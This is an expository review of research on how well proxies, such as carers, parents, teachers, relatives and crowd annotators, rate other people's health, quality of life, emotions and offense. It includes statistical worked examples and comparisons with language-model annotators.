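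The same analysis included a measure of how much the patient's behavioural symptoms distressed the carer. Its effect had the opposite sign to that of general burden, with more distressed carers giving higher ratings relative to the patient's. But when Römhild and colleagues tested each measure alone, both were associated with lower proxy ratings, so the combined result doesn't show that distress about behaviour makes carers too optimistic. They attribute the reversal to multicollinearity. Carers who are high on one measure are usually high on the other, so the combined analysis has to estimate the separate effects from the few carers for whom the two differ, and such estimates can easily change sign.

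The whole model accounted for only 8% of the variance in the gap between patients' and carers' ratings among carers at home. Even the effect of burden may have another explanation. Patients who fail to notice their own decline may be particularly tiring to look after and may also rate their lives too highly. The gap would then be largest for the most burdened carers even if those carers rated accurately.

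### Distortion, behaviour at home and real problems

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether depression leads caregivers to overreport children's problems. *Depressed Mood and Maternal Report of Child Behavior Problems* (Gartstein, Bridgett and colleagues, 2009) calls this idea the "depression–distortion" hypothesis. Richters reviewed 22 studies in 1992 and found too little evidence to conclude that distortion explained why depressed caregivers reported more problems. In *A matter of perspective?*, Bunker, Skafida and Davidson (2025) find that researchers still disagree about the cause and direction of the relationship.

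A depressed mother may report more problems because her child has more of them. Her depression may affect him, his problems may worsen her depression, or something else, such as a lack of money, may harm them both. Estimates from the Millennium Cohort Study support influence in both directions. When a child's noncognitive skills were one standard deviation better at age 3, his mother's mental health was 0.12 standard deviations better eight years later, slightly more than the effect of mothers on children.

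*Parental depression and child well-being*, a study of more than 3,000 families, reports how six-year-olds described their own emotions and behaviour in an interview with puppets. Children with a depressed parent reported more problems than other children. This suggests that depressed parents are right in at least some cases that their child has problems, although they could still exaggerate them.

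Another possibility is that children of depressed mothers behave worse at home than at school, so mothers and teachers both accurately rate the behavior they see. This could explain much of the difference between their ratings in the Millennium Cohort Study, but it fits the fathers' ratings less well. A father also sees the child at home, so the mother's mental health should predict his rating about as well as it predicts hers, but the coefficient was 0.155 for fathers' ratings and 0.281 for mothers'. The fathers' coefficient was still larger than the 0.058 for teachers, as one would expect if some of the problems at home were real. These differences are rough because there were so few fathers, and a child may behave differently with each parent.

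Bunker and colleagues compared parents' ratings of children in a Scottish cohort with teachers' ratings at age 10 and with the adolescents' own ratings at 14. At 10, parents in poor mental health disagreed more with teachers about the child's emotional symptoms than other parents did. At 14, parents who had ever been depressed for several days disagreed less with their children about these symptoms. The finding at 14 could mean that people who have been depressed are better at recognising distress in others.

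A simpler explanation is that parents with a history of depression tend to report more problems in general. On average, parents reported fewer emotional symptoms than the adolescents did. Anything that makes a parent report more symptoms will therefore offset part of this shared error and bring her ratings closer to the adolescent's, whether or not she has become more perceptive. The same tendency should move her ratings further from the adolescent's on any problem that parents already overreport. This happened with questions about getting on with other children. Parents reported more of these problems than adolescents did, and the gap was larger for parents with a history of depression. The tendency would also explain the disagreement with teachers, who reported fewer emotional symptoms than parents. Bunker and colleagues, however, conclude that disagreement depends on the particular behaviour.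 They also had to use different measures of parents' mental health at the two ages, so the comparison between ages is not exact.

Their study also raises a doubt about the Millennium Cohort comparison. Before comparing raters, Bunker and colleagues tested whether parents, teachers and adolescents responded to the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire in equivalent ways. Neither the conduct questions nor the hyperactivity questions measured a single trait, and parents' and teachers' answers about problems with other children did not seem to measure the same thing, so the researchers left all these comparisons out. Mothers and teachers may therefore rate different qualities even when they fill in the same form. The questions about emotional symptoms passed after the researchers relaxed the requirements for one question in each comparison. For these symptoms, the difference between mothers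 and teachers in the Millennium Cohort Study was as large as for the others.

### When disagreement is information

*Consistency of noncognitive skills and their relation to educational outcomes* reports that, in another UK cohort, parents' ratings of the same child at different ages had an average correlation of 0.59. The correlation between parents' and teachers' ratings was only 0.31. If each child has one true level of difficulty, this low agreement means that at least one group makes large errors.

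Bunker and colleagues question that assumption. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday behaviour as a performance that people adjust to their audience. A boy may stay calm in class and cry at home, and some autistic children deliberately hide their difficulties at school. The mother and the teacher then see different behaviour and may both describe it correctly, in which case the boy has one true value for home and another for school. The difference between the ratings could be the most useful information in his file, because it shows where he needs help.

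The choice of rater matters most for children at the extremes. In the Scottish data, raters disagreed more when ratings of difficulties, or of strengths such as kindness, were higher. A survey that asks only parents therefore misses the most about the children with the greatest difficulties.

A mother's rating of her son can differ from his teacher's both because he behaves differently at home and because she is depressed. A clinic that attributes the whole difference to his behavior at home will sometimes record her mood as a problem of his, while one that attributes it all to her error may overlook real distress. The clinic cannot tell from these two ratings alone how much each cause contributes. A rating from his father or the boy's own account would help, since both know what happens at home.

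### A rating can predict well and still be biased

Some researchers choose between raters by checking whose ratings best predict later outcomes. For *Comparing the reliability and predictive power of child, teacher, and guardian reports* (2022), Feng, Han and colleagues collected personality ratings of several thousand primary-school children in the Mianzhu region of China from the children themselves, their teachers and their guardians (mostly parents). Agreement was low, with an average correlation between 0.15 and 0.18 for each pair of raters. Teachers' ratings best predicted nearly all test scores a year later, as well as behaviour at school such as staying out of fights. Adding the children's and guardians' ratings to the teachers' hardly improved the predictions. Feng, Han and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers prioritise teachers' ratings.

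That is good advice for predicting how a child will do at school. But all the outcomes were school outcomes, and teachers see children at school, so the results don't show that a teacher knows better than a mother whether a child is anxious at home.

Bias can even make a rating more predictive. Imagine a school where kindness and ability are unrelated and marks depend only on ability. Accurate ratings of kindness would have a correlation of zero with marks. Now let kindness and ability each have a variance of 1, and suppose the teacher adds half a point to a child's kindness rating for every point of ability. Her ratings of kindness now have a correlation with marks of

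$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.45$$

They have become better predictors because they are worse measures of kindness.

A similar error may have occurred in Mianzhu. Teachers' ratings of different personality traits correlated with one another at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.39 for guardians' ratings. Feng and colleagues mention a halo effect as a possible reason, since a teacher who thinks well of a child may rate the child highly on everything. They also found that teachers gave the most consistent answers to different questions about the same trait. They take this as a sign of less measurement error, but a halo effect would also increase that consistency.

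Teachers might also predict well simply because they know a child's grades and disciplinary record. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* tested this and found that, among pupils with the same current record, teachers' ratings still predicted the following year's grades and discipline. The ratings were therefore not based only on that record, but they could still partly reflect ability, which may also predict who will improve.

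Del Bono and colleagues make the same distinction in response to the Chinese results, noting that a measure can be more predictive and also systematically biased. In their own data, parents were better informed than teachers despite the contamination. The child's true skill accounted for 41% of the variance in parents' ratings of hyperactivity at age 11, but only 18% in teachers' ratings. Contamination accounted for another 15% of the variance in parents' ratings and 42% in teachers' ratings. Most of the contamination in teachers' ratings arose because some teachers judge all kinds of behaviour more harshly than others do.

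Teachers' ratings are still useful for checking mothers' ratings. A harsh teacher may badly underrate a boy, but she is about as likely to teach the son of a healthy mother as the son of a depressed one. Her harshness therefore doesn't create a false association between mothers' depression and children's problems, whereas a mother's own errors can, even when they are smaller.

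## What the rater can observe and whose viewpoint the rater is asked to take

Carers would misjudge patients even if their own mood never affected a rating. They can't feel a patient's pain or worry, so they have to infer it from what he says and does. They also need something to compare his life with. His wife may compare it with his life before the illness, and a nurse may compare it with other patients' lives, so they can score it differently.

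### Visible problems and inner ones

*Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* (Kroenke, Stump and Monahan, 2022) compared the answers of 188 patients with those of their caregivers, most of whom were the patients' children or spouses. The patients were 65 or older, had at least one chronic condition and were mentally able to answer for themselves. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every caregiver gives the same score as the patient and about 0 when a caregiver's score is no closer to her own patient's than to another patient's. The correlation was 0.58 for pain, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.25 for depression.

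The pairs also answered 23 questions about common problems of old age. The table shows agreement on some of them, using a measure that can be read the same way.

| Problem | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Trouble hearing | 0.56 |
| Pain in the back, arms, legs or joints | 0.53 |
| Trouble walking or moving around | 0.49 |
| Feeling sad or depressed | 0.29 |
| Feeling nervous or anxious | 0.29 |
| Less interest or pleasure in doing things | 0.17 |
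| Trouble with urination | 0.07 |

Visibility explains much of this pattern but not all of it. Pain is as private as sadness, but people complain about it and stop doing things that hurt. Trouble with urination is physical, but other people don't see it. The oddest result is that agreement was only 0.06 on a depression-scale question about visible behavior, namely whether the patient has moved or spoken so slowly that other people could have noticed, or has been unusually restless.

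Patients were also less consistent about depression than about pain. When the researchers interviewed some of them again within 24 hours, the two depression scores agreed at 0.63 and the two pain scores at 0.92. No caregiver can reliably match an answer that the patient herself changes overnight. A standard correction divides the agreement between two raters by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. It was designed for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate here:

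$$\text{depression: } \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.92}} \approx 0.33 \qquad \text{pain: } \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.96}} \approx 0.62$$

Most of the difference between pain and depression remains. Some of it may be because few of these patients were depressed. Their average score was 5, and doctors usually investigate further only at 10 or above. When patients' scores are similar, even small errors make agreement look poor.

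*Evaluating the quality of life of cancer patients* (Sneeuw, Aaronson and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar but weaker pattern among 90 patients receiving chemotherapy in a Dutch hospital. Each patient answered seven questions on a five-point scale, and so did a close companion (usually the spouse), a physician and a nurse. Average agreement between patients and proxies was 0.60 for daily activities and pain, 0.43 for feelings and 0.37 for social activities. Physicians did worst on social activities, at 0.20, perhaps because they rarely see patients with their friends and families.

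### Worse on average, better for some

Limited access doesn't by itself make ratings consistently too high or too low. A wife who can't tell how anxious her husband is may give the answer that would fit most men his age. She then underrates his anxiety if he is very anxious and overrates it if he is very calm. Her rater slope is low because her ratings change less than his anxiety does.

Kroenke and colleagues found that patients and caregivers gave almost the same average scores (5.0 and 5.2 for depression, 4.1 and 4.3 for pain). But about a third of the caregivers' depression scores and about 60% of their anxiety scores differed from the patient's by more than the researchers' margin for measurement error. Caregivers mostly overstated symptoms when patients reported few and understated them when patients reported many.

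Some of this would happen without any bias. Patients with very high scores include many who happened to overstate their symptoms that day, so a second rating from anybody will tend to be lower. For depression, the correlation between patients' and caregivers' scores was 0.34, so patients who score two standard deviations above average will have caregivers' scores only about 0.7 above, on average. Patients whose caregivers score them two standard deviations above average will likewise rate themselves only about 0.7 above, so we could equally say that patients understate the problems their caregivers find severe. Kroenke and colleagues are right to warn clinicians that a caregiver's score will probably be too low for a patient who reports severe depression, but the pattern doesn't show that caregivers are particularly bad at recognizing severe cases.

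In most studies, proxies rate patients as worse off than the patients rate themselves. The companions in the Dutch hospital did so on five of the seven questions, and the difference was largest for feelings, at about half a standard deviation. Physicians reported more emotional problems than the patients did but less pain. Nurses' averages did not differ detectably from the patients'.

Some proxies err in the opposite direction from the average. Zini and Banfi (2021), in *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures*, describe an American study by Lapin and colleagues in which caregivers reported worse outcomes than patients on average, but 16–24% reported better ones. Raising every proxy score by the average difference would move those caregivers' ratings further from the patients' own.

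The average difference still matters when some groups rely on proxies more than others. According to *Patient-proxy agreement on change in acute stroke patient-reported outcome measures*, proxies answer for as many as 30% of stroke patients. If one treatment group in a trial has more proxies than the other, its treatment may look worse only because proxies filled in more of its forms.

### "How is she?" and "What would she say?"

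A man with dementia believes that he walks to the shops every day, although he hasn't left the house for a month. His daughter should answer "badly" if she is asked how well he gets about, but "well" if she is asked how he would describe it. The correct rating depends on whose viewpoint she is asked to take. AI developers use the second kind of instruction when they tell annotators to answer as members of some group would.

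Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, gave both instructions to the same relatives. They recruited 63 residents of ten Australian aged-care homes, 41 of them with mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and one relative of each. The residents filled in the QOL-ACC, a questionnaire with six questions about matters such as mobility, pain and emotional well-being. A score of 1 means full quality of life and 0 means a life no better than being dead. The relatives filled it in twice, first choosing the answer that "best describes your relative/friend's quality of life" and later the answer that "your relative/friend would choose".

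| Who answered, and how | Average score | Agreement with residents |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, for themselves | 0.768 | – |
| Relatives, giving their own view | 0.666 | 0.507 |
| Relatives, answering as the resident would | 0.642 | 0.557 |

When relatives answered as they thought the resident would, their average rating was slightly lower than when they gave their own view, and so further from the residents' average, though the difference between the two instructions was not statistically significant. Agreement still rose a little, which is possible because the agreement measure depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores as well as the difference in their averages. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the correlation with residents' scores rose from about 0.56 to 0.64. Relatives who took the resident's viewpoint may therefore have become slightly better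 at distinguishing happier residents from unhappier ones, while underestimating residents' ratings a little more on average.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. The confidence intervals for the two agreement figures overlap widely, and every relative gave their own view first, which may have influenced their later answers. Hutchinson and colleagues also report that relatives agreed better with residents on mobility, pain and activities when giving their own views, and on emotional well-being, independence and social connections when taking the resident's viewpoint. That would make sense, since mobility, pain and activities are easier to observe. But the paper's text and table give different agreement figures, so the results for single questions deserve little weight.

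A much larger body of evidence favours asking proxies what the patient would say. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 96 studies of people with dementia. Its main figures, as reported in *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* (Kinchin, 2025), show that proxies who gave their own view differed from patients by 0.53 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.25 for proxies who answered as they thought the patient would. Agreement was low with either instruction, at 0.26 and 0.36 respectively. The studies varied in their designs and patients, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

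Dagne and colleagues point out that there is no evidence on whether proxies keep to the viewpoint they are asked to take. Researchers can also be vague about which viewpoint they want. Kroenke and colleagues replaced "you" with "your loved one" in each question so that caregivers would answer from the patient's perspective, but "How often does your loved one feel sad?" reads more naturally as a request for the caregiver's own view.

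Carers don't agree on which viewpoint is more useful. Dagne and colleagues asked carers which viewpoint they would use when talking to health professionals. Of 29 carers who answered about pain in dementia, 11 preferred the patient's viewpoint, 7 their own, and 10 said either would do. Among 55 carers of people with multiple sclerosis, 19 preferred their own viewpoint and 13 the patient's.

Some questionnaires ask for both the proxy's own opinion and the other person's likely opinion. Caiels, Rand and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the views of being a proxy*, spoke to 35 paid and 8 unpaid carers in England. Both kinds of carer found it hard to say how someone else felt, particularly about dignity or control over daily life, and easier to answer about food and drink. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* reports that proxies were comfortable judging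 such feelings once they could give the two opinions separately. A carer can then record both that a woman is safe and that she doesn't feel safe, instead of having to choose between them on a form with one box.

### Comparing with the past or with other residents

Two raters can know the same facts and take the same viewpoint but still disagree about what counts as a good life. Suppose a woman who used to run a choir now joins in the singing at her care home once a week. Her son may see how much she has lost, while a nurse may see one of the most active residents.

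*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* (Kinghorn and Afentou, 2020) reports that Makai and colleagues found little agreement between relatives and staff in Dutch nursing homes. Makai and colleagues suggested that relatives may compare residents with how they used to be, while staff may compare them with other residents. Kinchin likewise suggests that relatives keep thinking of the person as they were before the dementia. Such memories can also help. The unpaid carers interviewed by Caiels and colleagues drew on what the patient used to like, which may be the best guide available when someone can no longer say what they want.

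In Kinghorn and Afentou's own study, raters disagreed widely even though they all had the same information. Members of the British public read short descriptions of four invented people and rated each person's well-being from 0 to 1. For a 68-year-old with dementia who lived alone, 61 people gave scores ranging from 0 to 0.93. Some focused on the son who visited and the neighbour who looked in, others on the difficulties. Raters' standards also changed with the person described. Achievement meant a career for people of working age, but it could mean living independently or getting to the shop for the person with dementia. The scores raters gave their own lives had no visible relation to those they gave the invented people, so there was no sign of projection, at least onto strangers described on paper.

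If relatives compare residents' present lives with a better past, we would expect them to give lower ratings than staff do. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia*, found no such difference in a pooled sample of 1,290 (average difference 0.06, confidence interval −0.08 to 0.19). This makes a large, consistent difference unlikely, but relatives and staff can give the same average rating while disagreeing about individual residents.

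Staff also have an interest in the result. Paid carers told Caiels and colleagues that a very low rating might reflect badly on them. For example, they said, an outsider might think they had neglected a resident who is unclean because of behaviour linked to his condition. This concern could lead staff to give higher ratings, whatever comparison they use. If researchers look only at averages, it might also hide a tendency to judge residents harshly.

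There is little evidence about which group comes closer to the patient's own view. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, studied people receiving care at home in Japan and found that nurses' ratings followed the patients' more closely than relatives' did. But patients answered four questions about their mood and satisfaction, while proxies used a different six-question scale, so the comparison depends partly on how well the two questionnaires match. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life* cites a recommendation that staff rather than relatives complete one well-being questionnaire for care-home residents until there is more evidence.

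### Whether the patient's answer is the right standard

All these comparisons use the patient's answer as the reference point, but patients make errors too. Let $\theta$ be the patient's true state, $e_p$ the proxy's error and $e_s$ the patient's own error. The proxy's rating is $p = \theta + e_p$ and the patient's rating is $s = \theta + e_s$, so the difference between them is

$$p - s = e_p - e_s$$

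If a man's true fitness is 60 out of 100, and he rates it 70 while his wife rates it 55, her rating is 15 points below his but only 5 points below the true value.

Sneeuw and colleagues had four raters for each patient, so they could check which rater disagreed with the rest. In 73 of 621 comparisons, one rater differed from each of the other three by more than one point on the five-point scale. That rater was the patient 26 times, the physician 20 times, the companion 15 times and the nurse 12 times. If all four had been equally likely to be the outlier, the expected count for each would have been about 18.

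Sneeuw and colleagues think many of these patients gave doubtful answers. When asked for the hardest activity they could keep up for two minutes, with running at a fast pace as the top answer, six patients reported a high level of fitness. Each patient's companion, physician and nurse all said the patient could manage only moderate to very light activity. The proxies were probably right, since these patients were in hospital for chemotherapy and the research assistants had noticed suspect answers on several occasions. But the researchers had told the proxies to answer as the patient would, so failing to predict the patient's mistaken answer counted as an error.

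When three raters disagree with one about an inner state, that is much weaker evidence that the one is wrong. In five of the six cases about overall quality of life, the patient was the one who disagreed. The companion, physician and nurse may have agreed with one another because of a shared bias, as all three saw the same tired person in bed and none of them knew how he felt.

Adaptation to illness raises a harder problem, because the patient may not be mistaken. Suppose a woman rated her life 8 out of 10 before she lost the ability to walk, and rates it 8 again two years later, while her husband rates it 5. She may be as content as before because she has found other pleasures, in which case he is wrong about how she feels. Or she may now compare herself with people who are much sicker, so that she sincerely gives an 8 to a life she would once have given a 6. Researchers call this change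 of standard *response shift*, and Kroenke and colleagues list it among the reasons patients may report milder problems than their proxies do. Her husband's 5 doesn't show which explanation is right, since he may be rating her mobility or his own sense of what they have lost.

Dementia can also reduce people's awareness of their difficulties. In the Australian study, residents with cognitive impairment rated their quality of life almost as highly as those without it (0.759 compared with 0.786). Some researchers attribute such results to declining awareness. Hutchinson and colleagues cite Clare's objection that this explanation is too simple, because awareness also depends on psychiatric and social factors. It may also be that the impaired residents really were about as content as the others.

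There is a good case for asking people with mild or moderate dementia directly. In an earlier study cited by Hutchinson and colleagues, residents thought aloud as they completed the QOL-ACC. Those who scored at least 17 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test understood the questions as intended and could think about their own lives when answering. Only five of the 63 residents in the comparison with relatives scored below 17. Kinchin argues that researchers turn to proxies too early, and that this can affect which treatments patients receive. When the UK body NICE rejected the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in 2024, one of its concerns was that proxy ratings may have underestimated patients' quality of life.

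A patient who understands a question may still answer it differently the next time. Kinchin notes that people with moderate to severe dementia give inconsistent answers when they repeat a common health questionnaire. In Lewy body dementia, attention can change greatly within hours, so a patient may accurately describe how she feels that morning but not how she has felt over the past month.

Whether a difference between the proxy's rating and the patient's counts as proxy error depends on the question. If the question is about something other evidence can settle, such as the number of falls last week, a record can show who is wrong. If it asks what the patient would say, and she can still say it, a difference is the proxy's error, apart from any day-to-day variation in her answers. If it asks how she feels now, and she understands the question and has no reason to hide anything, the proxy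 is probably wrong, but no outside measurement can prove it. If it asks for the proxy's own view of her quality of life, the proxy and the patient may be applying different standards, so a difference alone doesn't show that either is wrong.

When a patient can no longer answer, researchers can only estimate a proxy's accuracy by extrapolating from patients who can. Sneeuw and colleagues were optimistic about this, having found large differences between patient and proxy in only 10% of comparisons for patients who spent more than half the day in bed, compared with 24% for moderately impaired patients. But the group in bed contained only seven patients, and proxies may agree more with very ill patients because the lowest answer is obvious. In dementia, by contrast, Kinchin reports that proxies' own views tend to differ more from patients' answers as cognitive impairment gets worse. A daughter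 who predicted her father's answers well while he could still give them may therefore be less accurate once he cannot.

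## Raters who answer for a group of people

Unlike a daughter rating her father, most annotators have never met the people they answer for. At best, a developer can recruit annotators who resemble those people in age, gender, race or politics. The annotators then guess what one stranger felt, or how a group would react to a remark. Researchers can check these guesses because the people being rated, unlike patients with advanced dementia, can usually answer for themselves.

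### Reading a stranger's emotions

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected screenshots of 729 social media posts from the 123 people in the United States who wrote them. These users ticked every emotion they thought each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six annotators then did the same for each post. Three were in-group raters, who shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three were out-group raters, who differed from the user in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled every post.

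To compare the labels, Li and colleagues used a score called F1. Suppose an author ticks joy and pride, and an annotator ticks joy, excitement and admiration. One of the annotator's three ticks is right, so her *precision* is 1/3. She found one of the author's two emotions, so her *recall* is 1/2. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = 0.4$$

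A perfect match scores 1, and an annotator who finds none of the author's emotions scores 0. *Macro F1* is the average of the separate scores for each emotion, so grief counts as much as joy even though people post about grief less often. The table gives the macro F1 of each group's majority vote. The last column shows F1 after the researchers merged the labels into seven broad categories.

| Who labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, broad categories |
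|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

All of these scores are low. Some of the errors come from mistaking joy for excitement, but even with broad categories the annotators often chose a different kind of emotion from the author's. In-group annotators did only slightly better than out-group annotators, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.28 when Li and colleagues scored annotators individually. The advantage is statistically significant, but too small to make an annotator of the same age, gender and race a good guide to how the author felt.

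The advantage looks much larger in their median scores per post. The median F1 was 0.29 for the in-group majority and zero for the out-group majority, which means the out-group majority found none of the author's emotions on at least half the posts. A small change in how often annotators find one match can move the median a long way, because people tick only a few emotions per post and a single match lifts the score from zero to around 0.3 or higher.

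The models did better because they had higher recall, finding more of the authors' emotions. The emotions they ticked were right about as often as those ticked by in-group annotators. The voting rule may account for part of the models' lead. An emotion that only one of three human annotators noticed did not count, and individual annotators had higher recall (0.39 in-group, 0.35 out-group) than the majority votes did, although the two sets of averages are calculated slightly differently. The models were also biased towards finding some emotion. Authors marked 6.3% of their posts as neutral, but the models' majority vote marked only 0.1% as neutral. Adding the author's age group, gender and race to the models' instructions made a statistically detectable difference but left the median F1 at 0.4.

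Some posts don't show what their author felt. Annotators and models did well when an author wrote "happy" or "thank you", but badly on a post introducing a dove called Toki, for which the author had ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many of the hardest posts were replies in Reddit discussions that the annotators couldn't see. The authors' labels may also be wrong, since some posts were up to a year old and the authors may have forgotten how they felt. Two of the researchers checked for labels that had no reasonable basis in the post, and the team flagged 9.2%. They kept these labels in the analysis because only the author can say what they felt.

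### Predicting what offends another political group

A group's reaction to a remark might be easier to predict than one person's, because individual quirks average out. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 2,300 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The researchers recruited 753 Democrats, Republicans and Independents in the United States, and aimed for at least six raters from each group on every comment. Raters said how offensive they found a comment and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers call the second kind of answer "vicarious offense".

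One comment, for instance, called for Donald Trump and everyone associated with the 2021 attack on the Capitol to go to prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected Independents to feel the same, but Independents did not.

The researchers compared majority answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the table, the first column of figures shows how well the predictors' own opinions matched the predicted group's opinions, and the second shows how well their predictions matched them. Both columns cover 1,110 comments on general topics. The last column comes from a later analysis of the same dataset.

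| Predictors and target group | Own opinions (2023) | Predictions (2023) | Predictions (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Democrats predicting Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
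| Republicans predicting Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the hardest group to predict and the worst at predicting others. The 2023 figures support this, but the differences are small. More importantly, the first two columns suggest that perspective-taking hardly helped. Averaged over the six rows, the predictors' own opinions and their predictions both matched the target group at 0.39. Independents would have represented Republicans slightly better by just saying what offended Independents. The raters answered both kinds of question in the same survey, so their own reactions may have influenced their predictions.

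On abortion, predictions were much worse. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about which comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched what Democrats said no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A developer who used agreement between the two predicting groups as a quality check would have missed this shared bias. Independents' own opinions about the abortion comments matched Republicans' opinions at 0.36, but their predictions of Republicans' opinions matched them at only 0.15. Independents may have overestimated how much Republicans differed from them. On guns, even the groups' own opinions agreed no better than chance, so little can be learned about perspective-taking from those comments.

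The later analysis, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion about who predicts badly. It combined comments on all topics and used another measure of agreement. Democrats scored lowest at predicting both Republicans and Independents, and the researchers describe them as the most isolated group. In the 2023 analysis, Democrats had been slightly better than Republicans at predicting Independents. Both papers analyse the same raters' answers, so neither ranking of the parties deserves much confidence. Independents were better than Republicans at predicting Democrats in both analyses, although the difference in the 2024 paper is tiny.

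A group whose members disagree with one another is also hard to predict, however well outsiders understand it. Pandita and colleagues report agreement between individual raters of 0.14 among Republicans, 0.18 among Democrats and 0.21 among Independents. If $\rho$ is the agreement between two individuals, the expected agreement between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ people is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

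For two panels of six Republicans, this is about 0.49. The formula applies to averages, and majority votes usually agree less, so even other Republicans probably could not have predicted the Republican majority better than this. Independents' 0.35 looks fairly good against that limit. The corresponding limits are about 0.56 for Democrats and 0.61 for Independents, so Republicans may have seemed the least understood group partly because they disagreed most among themselves.

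Party labels can also hide differences within a party. Agreement between the majority opinion of Democratic women and that of all other raters was only 0.09, compared with 0.32 for Democrats as a whole. Careless raters or small samples may partly explain the low agreement. When Pandita and colleagues removed 25 raters who rarely agreed with anyone, the figure for Democratic women rose to 0.21. But removing people who disagree raises agreement almost by definition, and some of those people may have sincerely held unusual views.

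Pandita and colleagues suggest that Independents could stand in for the other two groups when money is short. But they warn against relying on this too heavily, because some offensive remarks use coded language that only the targeted group recognises. Raters who usually predict a group well could miss these remarks.

### Predicting how many people would object

A majority vote treats a comment that offends 51% of a group the same as one that offends 99%. Amin and colleagues asked for percentages instead. They added ratings from non-binary people to a dataset by Duan and colleagues (2025), in which women and men in the United States had rated 120 online comments. One set of raters in each group said how toxic they personally found a comment. Separate raters, who never saw those answers, estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call it "toxic" or "very toxic". Language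 models also made these estimates.

The percentage of direct raters who called a comment toxic served as the true value. An average of 55 women and 54 men rated each comment, but only 15 non-binary people did. When half of a group finds a comment toxic, a panel of 15 typically misses the whole group's percentage by about 13 points, and a panel of 55 misses it by about 7. Errors in estimates for non-binary people therefore look somewhat larger than they are.

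People who estimated these percentages tended to guess too low, possibly out of caution. An average of 63% of non-binary raters found each comment toxic, so moving every guess towards 50% to be safe would make the guesses too low on average. Because many people made the same mistake, averaging more of their guesses helped at first and then stopped helping, as the formula for averaging predicts when raters share a bias.

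In Amin and colleagues' data, out-group raters did worse than in-group raters, especially when women predicted men's judgments. The paper illustrates the problem with the direction that had the smaller error, using the example of men who underestimate how many women would object to harassment.

A single estimate from a good model was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three groups. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings. That sounds paradoxical, because the women were reporting their own opinions and the model was guessing. But one woman can only say "toxic" or "not toxic", so her answer is a very rough estimate of a percentage. If a proportion $f$ of women find a comment toxic, the mean squared error of $k$ direct ratings is

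$$\frac{f(1-f)}{k}$$

When 60% of women find a comment toxic, a single direct rating has an expected squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of that share. Averaging four ratings reduces the error to 0.06, which is still a typical miss of about 24 percentage points, so matching four direct ratings is not a demanding standard. A model that always guesses 20 points too high has a squared error of 0.04, which makes it more accurate than the average of five women's ratings but less accurate than the average of seven. Asking the model repeatedly does not remove its bias, and in the experiment it brought only modest gains.

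The choice of model mattered more, enough to decide whether the estimates were better or worse than those of human predictors. The larger model did not always do better. Adding definitions of the toxicity levels to the question generally improved the estimates of two GPT models, but also adding three example comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

### Imagining the group and judging for it

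Amin and colleagues divide a predictor's bias into *representation bias*, which comes from imagining the wrong mix of people, and *processing bias*, which comes from drawing the wrong answer from that mental picture. In their example, an older annotator estimates how young people would react to the slang word "slay". She might think mainly of the few young people she knows, who may not be typical. She might also read the word as a threat, although young people use it as praise.

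If $\mu_r$ is the representation bias and $\mu_p$ is the processing bias, the squared total is

$$(\mu_r + \mu_p)^2 = \mu_r^2 + \mu_p^2 + 2\mu_r\mu_p$$

Suppose two biases each make the estimate 10 points too low. The square of their total is 0.04, twice the sum of their squares. If one of them instead makes the estimate 10 points too high, the two biases cancel out.

Amin and colleagues argue that a person's two biases tend to skew their judgments in the same direction, because people mix with others like themselves and also judge by their own standards. A man who knows few women who object to sexual remarks may also be slow to find such remarks offensive himself. A language model learns about a group mainly from its training text, while later training in following instructions shapes how it answers. The researchers suggest that the model's two sources of error are less likely to reinforce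 each other than a person's.

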